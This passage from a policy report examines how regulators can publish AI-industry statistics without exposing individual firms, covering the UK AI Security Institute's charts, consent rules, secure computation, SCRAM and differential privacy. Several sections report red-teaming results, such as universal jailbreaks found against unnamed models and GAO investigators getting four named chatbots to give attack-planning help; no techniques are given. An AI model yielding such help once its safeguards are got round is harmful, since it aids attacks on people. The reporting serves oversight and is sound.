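Other regulators could undo the Office's precautions. New York and Illinois will have their own reporting laws from the start of 2027, with a 72-hour deadline and essentially the same definition of an incident, according to Fischer and Presta. If California published incidents by kind and another state published the same incidents by quarter, readers could combine the two to help identify the firms. A public investigation can also reveal which firm was involved. The European Union's AI Office opened one into the Hugging Face attack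 after judging OpenAI's disclosure insufficient.

### The UK institute's unnamed models

The UK report covers test scores instead of incidents, but it also includes dates that readers can use in trying to identify firms. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems and focuses on models released between 2022 and October 2025. Among other things, the institute tests whether models can break into computers, help with laboratory work in chemistry and biology, or copy themselves to other machines, and how hard it is to get past developers' safeguards.

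The charts and notes do not identify the model or developer behind any result. The institute says it wanted to show broad trends and not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". It says it withheld details of its most dangerous tests for a different reason, to prevent misuse.

Many of the institute's charts show models individually, although it calls its results aggregated. It averages each model's success over several attempts and tasks, but not across models. In some charts, a line rises whenever a model beats the previous best score, so each step shows that model's exact score. Publishing the highest speedup in the invented index had the same weakness, because it hid only the leader's identity.

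Readers can often identify the model here because the horizontal axis gives each model's release date. If a reader can date a point to within three weeks either way, and only one developer released a leading model in those six weeks, the score must belong to that model. If two developers did, the reader may still be able to tell their models apart, because the AI Security Institute marks on some charts whether a model is a "reasoning" model, trained by its developer to work through problems step by step.

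Other scales also give clues. One chart plots how persuasive models are against the computing power used to train them. For proprietary models whose developers have not disclosed that figure, the institute used Epoch AI's estimates, which a reader could look up by model name. Another chart uses SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks on which many developers announce their own results. A reader could match the charted scores to those announcements, but would learn little from a score that was already public.

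For some models released before 2025, the institute tested a later version but plotted the score at the original release date. Even a reader who identifies the right model might therefore think it had abilities at launch that it gained only months later.

### Weak safeguards without dates

The institute is more protective in its results on safeguards. It compares two models, called A and B, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts searched each one for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. They needed 10 minutes to find one for Model A and more than seven hours for Model B, about 40 times as long. The institute gives no exact release dates, so many pairs of models could fit.

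The surrounding text mentions OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that had strengthened their safeguards, which is weak evidence that one of them developed Model B. It contains no similar clue about Model A, whose developer has more to lose from being recognised.

Withholding the names of weakly protected models may hinder customers more than attackers. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. An attacker can try these on every model in an afternoon. A hospital choosing an AI system is less likely to run such tests, and it cannot tell from the report which systems to avoid.

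### What naming might cost

In 2026 the institute published posts that name the models it tested. Readers of these posts can compare developers and ask a particular one how it plans to respond to a bad result. They can also use the posts to identify models in the earlier charts. If a post gave a named older model's score on the same test for comparison, a reader could look for that score at the right date in the 2025 report and confirm the match.

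Naming models alongside their scores on dangerous abilities may reveal little that a careful reader could not already work out. Naming a model with weak safeguards is riskier, because it directs attackers to a target before the developer has fixed the problem. The institute could avoid this by waiting for the fix or asking for the developer's consent.

The larger risk is that the institute could lose some of its access to models. Developers give it access, sometimes before release or with different safeguards from the public version. A developer that disliked the institute's published results could offer access later, or to fewer versions. The public might never find out, because the developer would have little reason to announce the change. But refusing to cooperate with a government tester could damage a developer's reputation, and developers benefit from hearing about weaknesses before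 criminals find them.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, named the AI platforms it tested but did not say which one produced each detailed finding. In covert tests in spring 2026, its investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained information from each that could help someone carry out an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Because the GAO named all four, its overall finding reveals the result for each. The detailed findings came from two scenarios, an explosive device and an attack on the electrical grid, with two platforms randomly assigned to each.

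An outsider has only even odds of guessing which scenario a given platform was in. A developer may be able to do better, because the tests triggered refusals and account suspensions that it could look for in its own records. If it found the investigators' sessions and learned its own scenario, only one of its three rivals could share it, so the odds that any given rival was in the other scenario would be two in three. If two developers compared records and found that they had shared a scenario, they would know that the remaining two platforms were in the other one.

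## Consent, added noise and secure computation with a handful of contributors

An agency may still publish a total that fails a disclosure test. Some agencies ask the exposed firms for permission, and others warn them and publish anyway. Cryptographers and statisticians have also developed ways to calculate the total without collecting the firms' figures in one place and to add random noise to the result.

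### Asking firms for permission

The US Geological Survey prints a W for "withheld" in its mineral tables in place of any figure that would disclose a company's data, which can happen when only one or two companies mine a mineral. The Economic Research Service would instead publish a figure dominated by one respondent if that respondent agreed in writing.

The National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS), another farm agency, had a stricter procedure in 2004, according to *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*. Everyone at risk of disclosure had to agree, anyone could later withdraw, and the agreements came up for renewal every five years. NASS also had to decide that publication was in the industry's interest, and it allowed no such exceptions for its Census of Agriculture. The Census Bureau and the Energy Information Administration (EIA) asked for permission in some surveys,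 and the Bureau of Economic Analysis did so very rarely.

NASS's condition matters because one firm's permission can expose another. Suppose three firms contribute 90, 9 and 1 to a total of 100, and the agency publishes the total because the largest firm agrees. The largest firm can then subtract its own 90 and estimate the second firm's figure at 10, which is only 11 percent too high, even though nobody asked the second firm for permission.

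Publishing a figure can expose a firm that contributed nothing to it. In the invented breakdown by chip type, publishing C's withheld figure would reveal A's. The regulator would therefore need A's permission as well as C's, which would effectively give A a veto over a figure that is entirely C's.

The right to withdraw gives a firm limited protection because the firm can't recall figures that are already public. If its figures change slowly, readers can use the public ones to estimate the next.

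### Publishing without protection

EIA published some of its energy supply data without any disclosure protection, after inviting comments and warning the companies that a figure might come from fewer than three of them. The sensitive figures were typically those for states and refining districts. EIA judged that withholding them, and enough other figures to prevent readers from calculating them, would seriously reduce the data's value to the public.

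Unlike the farm agencies, EIA did not let the companies veto publication in these cases. An AI regulator could follow the same procedure, and the case for it is strongest where outsiders can already make good estimates, as with installed computing power.

### Adding up figures that nobody else sees

With all of these methods, the agency still holds every firm's exact figure, and a spy could steal them all at once. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that companies often refused to disclose their cyberattack losses to a third party for this reason.

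Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined figures without showing those figures to anyone. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed using it to add up banks' risks. Their method for a sum can be done by hand. Suppose developers A, B and C have 40, 25 and 20 units of computing power, and everyone knows the total is below 1,000.

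1. Each developer privately sends a random number from 0 to 999 to each of the others.
2. Each takes its own figure, adds the random numbers it received and subtracts the ones it sent. If the result is outside the range from 0 to 999, it adds or subtracts 1,000 until the result is inside. It then publishes the result.
3. Anyone can add up the three published numbers and subtract 1,000 until the answer is below 1,000.

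| Invented developer | Own figure | Received | Sent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 320 and 880 | 700 and 150 | 390 |
| B | 25 | 700 and 45 | 320 and 610 | 840 |
| C | 20 | 150 and 610 | 880 and 45 | 855 |

The published numbers add up to 2,085, which gives the correct total of 85. The random numbers cancel out because one developer adds each of them and another subtracts it. The 390 that A publishes could equally well have come from any other figure, since the random numbers could have been different.

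Abbe and colleagues prove that the published numbers reveal only their sum, as long as everyone follows the steps and nobody colludes. But B can still subtract its own 25 from the total of 85 and learn that A and C total 60. If B and C pool their figures, they can calculate A's exactly.

Abbe and colleagues nevertheless write that nobody can "reverse-engineer" such totals to learn about individual firms, which is a stronger claim than they prove. They illustrate the method with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. If those loans had been secret, each bank could have subtracted its own from each quarter's total to find the combined lending of its two rivals. They also suggest that the method could help regulators in different countries cooperate, but if only two countries took part, each would learn the other's figure exactly.

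### What SCRAM hid and what it published

Researchers at MIT used a related method on real company secrets. In *SCRAM*, de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) introduced a system called Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement (SCRAM), which uses homomorphic encryption to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

Each company enters its security measures, incidents and losses in a spreadsheet and encrypts it. The system adds up the matching cells without being able to read them, and the totals stay encrypted. Every company then has to use its own secret key to help unlock the totals, so any company can keep them locked by refusing. A thief who broke into the system would find only encrypted data.

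Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues reported in *Mind the Gap* that six companies took part in the 2020 trial, while MIT News reported seven in *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. One company had formatted its data wrongly, according to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), which might explain the difference. The companies averaged 50,000 employees and reported 50 incidents between them.

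The researchers published the security failures that had cost the group most. Three had each cost it over \$1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting data through unauthorised ports (channels into a network that should be closed), and managing security logs badly. They also found that every company said it had blocked unauthorised ports.

That finding reveals each company's answer because the count was unanimous. Anyone who knew that a certain bank had taken part would know that it claimed to have blocked its ports, and that some companies making this claim had lost money through those ports anyway. The companies were protected here because the researchers did not name them, not because of the encryption. Most readers could guess the participants in a similar study of frontier AI developers.

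In a later run, 25 companies rated themselves on 22 security measures and reported their incidents. Reynolds and colleagues describe the results that SCRAM calculated:

- for each measure, the average rating and the number of companies at each of four ratings;
- for each measure, how often it had failed and how much the failures had cost;
- the number of incidents and their total cost;
- the number of incidents in each of five cost bands, the highest of which was over \$5 million.

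This adds up to 161 figures about 25 companies, and many of the figures are linked. A company could blame up to five failed measures for an incident, and the cost was then split evenly between them. In an invented example, five measures each show one failure and a cost of exactly \$1.6 million. A reader would suspect a single incident that cost \$8 million. If the bands also show one incident over \$5 million and none between \$500,000 and \$5 million, the reader can be sure. The reader would then know the cost of one company's worst incident and which five measures failed, without decrypting anything. A news report of a large breach at about that time could identify the company.

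Magrefty, an MIT student, tested SCRAM for this weakness in a 2024 master's thesis, *Advancing SCRAM*. Magrefty used linear programming, which economists have also used on employment statistics, to show that the totals revealed sensitive information about individual participants. Andrew Lo, who co-wrote both the 2011 proposal and the paper introducing SCRAM, was one of the thesis advisers.

Participants could in principle build a disclosure test into the calculation. Abbe and colleagues note that general methods exist for computing any function securely, though the more complicated ones may be too slow. Developers could check whether their total passed the p-percent rule, and reveal it only if it did, without anyone learning who was largest. SCRAM as built in 2020 could only count and add, but this test has to compare figures to find the two largest.

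Encryption also makes mistakes and lies harder to find. The MIT researchers could not look at individual entries to correct them, although they later added an automatic check before a company could submit its data. Abbe and colleagues argue that firms have little reason to lie when their figures are safe, and would use spot checks and penalties to deal with those that do. But firms still have a reason to lie if they expect rivals to work out their figures from the total. To verify developers' figures, an AI regulator would have to inspect their records, and would then learn some of the secrets that the encryption was meant to keep from it.

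### Adding noise to the answer

Encryption can't prevent differencing either. Smith (2015), in *The Privacy of Secured Computations*, gives the example of a department's average salary before and after one professor resigns. If ten professors earn an average of \$100,000 and the nine who remain earn an average of \$98,000, the one who left earned \$118,000, however securely the university calculated the averages.

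Differential privacy limits what readers can learn from the answer itself. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as a technology that quantifies the privacy risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. The agency adds random noise to a figure before publishing it, and the amount of noise depends on how much any one contributor could change the figure. Formally, a randomised method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one contributor's entry, and any set of possible results $S$,

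$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, no result can be more than $e$, or about 2.72, times as likely with one value for a firm as with another. If a spy initially thinks developer A's speedup is equally likely to be 1 or 4, the spy can be at most 73 percent sure of either after seeing the published figure.

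Differential privacy's guarantee holds even if a spy has stolen the other four developers' figures. Unlike the minimum-count, dominance and p-percent rules, it does not depend on a judgement about what readers already know.

The price is the size of the noise. Suppose the regulator publishes the average speedup of five developers, and counts any speedup below 1 as 1 and any above 4 as 4. If one developer's figure changed from 1 to 4, the average would change by $3/5 = 0.6$. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero, with a scale equal to this largest possible change divided by $\varepsilon$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times the scale, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ it is

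$$\sqrt{2}\times\frac{0.6}{1} \approx 0.85.$$

The average itself can only lie between 1 and 4. Before the regulator published anything, somebody who thought every value in that range equally likely would have an uncertainty of 0.87, measured in the same way. In the invented index with an average of 1.84, about one release in eight would be below 1, which would mean AI was slowing research down.

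| Invented release of an average speedup | $\varepsilon$ for each release | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 firms, once | 1 | 0.00085 |
| Five firms, once | 1 | 0.85 |
| Five firms, four quarterly releases | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Five firms, once | 5 | 0.17 |

With 5,000 firms, one firm can barely move the average, so a tiny amount of noise hides that firm's contribution. NIST (2025) warns in general terms that small groups stand out more and may need more noise.

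Quarterly releases are much worse because readers can combine them. If the regulator added fresh noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ every quarter and the speedups hardly changed, readers could average the four releases and halve the noise. To keep the year's total $\varepsilon$ at 1, the regulator can give each quarter only $\varepsilon = 1/4$, which makes the noise in each release four times as large. Averaging the four figures would still leave an error of 1.7, twice that of a single yearly release. A regulator using this method should therefore publish once a year.

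Raising $\varepsilon$ to 5 makes the average usable, with noise of 0.17, but it also raises the limit on how much one developer's figure can change the probability of a result, from a factor of 2.72 to a factor of 148. A spy who started with even odds could become 99 percent sure. The ceiling of 4 is also a problem, because if AI progress took some developers to a speedup of 8, the regulator would count it as 4 and miss the change. Raising the ceiling to 10 would triple the noise.

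The Census Bureau's random factors in County Business Patterns were milder noise that hid a firm's exact figure but not its approximate size. Two MIT theses looked for an intermediate method for SCRAM. Pence (2022), in *Beyond Cryptography*, developed an alternative called deniable privacy for counts with few contributors, because SCRAM's users could tolerate little noise. Magrefty concluded that existing privacy methods were inadequate for small datasets and proposed two new ones. One turns each firm's number into yes-or-no questions and uses randomised response, in which respondents sometimes give a random answer instead of the true one.

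A basic version with five developers shows how hard this is. Suppose the regulator asks whether each developer's speedup is at least 2. Each developer tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the developer tosses again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. Nobody else, including the regulator, can be sure that any one answer is true. The regulator can estimate the true number of yeses by doubling the number it received and subtracting 2.5. This estimate has a standard deviation of nearly two developers, and if all five answered yes, it would be an impossible 7.5. Magrefty designed his version to lose less accuracy than the basic one, and argues that it balances privacy and usefulness. His other method groups similar values together and publishes a summary of each group. In the invented index, though, the leader at 3.1 has no similar developer to share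 a group with.

### Publishing a less precise figure

A regulator could also publish a true but less precise statement. The table uses the same five developers, with a total of 100 units. B has 25 units and good estimates for C, D and E, which add up to 35 units, give or take 7.

| What the public sees (invented) | What B learns about A's 40 units | What a policymaker can still learn |
|---|---|---|
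| Exact total of 100 | 33 to 47 | Size and growth of the industry |
| Total is between 80 and 120 | 13 to 67 | Rough size, but growth of nearly half could go unseen |
| Exact total, a year late | 33 to 47 a year ago | Last year's size and growth |
| Only that the total rose | Almost nothing | Direction, but not size or speed |
| Exact total, with C, D and E publishing their own figures | Exactly 40 | The size of the industry and of each named firm |

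The band hides A's figure well because its width adds to B's uncertainty. Delaying publication, which the Agri Stats settlement also requires, adds no uncertainty about last year's figure, and it hides A's current figure only if A has changed unpredictably since. If A's computing power could have grown by 1.5 to 3 times over the year, B would put it between about 50 and 141 now. A policymaker would get the exact total, but perhaps too late to act on it.

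Publishing only the direction of change would also have hidden much more about A's invented training pause. From the exact quarterly totals, B could calculate that A's use had fallen by between 3.8 and 4.8 units, and use that to work out A's normal use. If the regulator had said only that the total fell, B would know that its own use had risen by 0.5 units and that C, D and E had probably not cut back. It could conclude that A's use had fallen by more than 0.5 units, but would learn almost nothing about A's size.

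The public would lose just as much information, because a rise of 1 percent and a doubling would produce the same statement. Four rises in a row could mean almost no growth or very rapid growth. A regulator could make the statements more useful by choosing a threshold in advance, such as a total of 200 units, and announcing when the industry passed it. That would be enough for a policy that started at the threshold. Readers would know the total almost exactly when it crossed a threshold, so the regulator should avoid setting several thresholds close together.

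When a company voluntarily discloses its own figure, the public can question it and compare it with the company's other statements. But developers choose what to disclose, and each disclosure makes the other companies' figures easier to infer from an industry total. Suppose the regulator has published the total of 100, and B and C then announce their figures. D now knows those two figures as well as its own, and can estimate A at 45. If E also announces its 5 units, D knows A's figure exactly, although A has announced nothing.

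Before each new release, the regulator could look up which figures developers had already published, subtract them from the total and test what was left. With B and C public, the remaining 55 units would fail the p-percent rule at $p = 15$, so the regulator would withhold the total. It could do nothing about totals it had already published.
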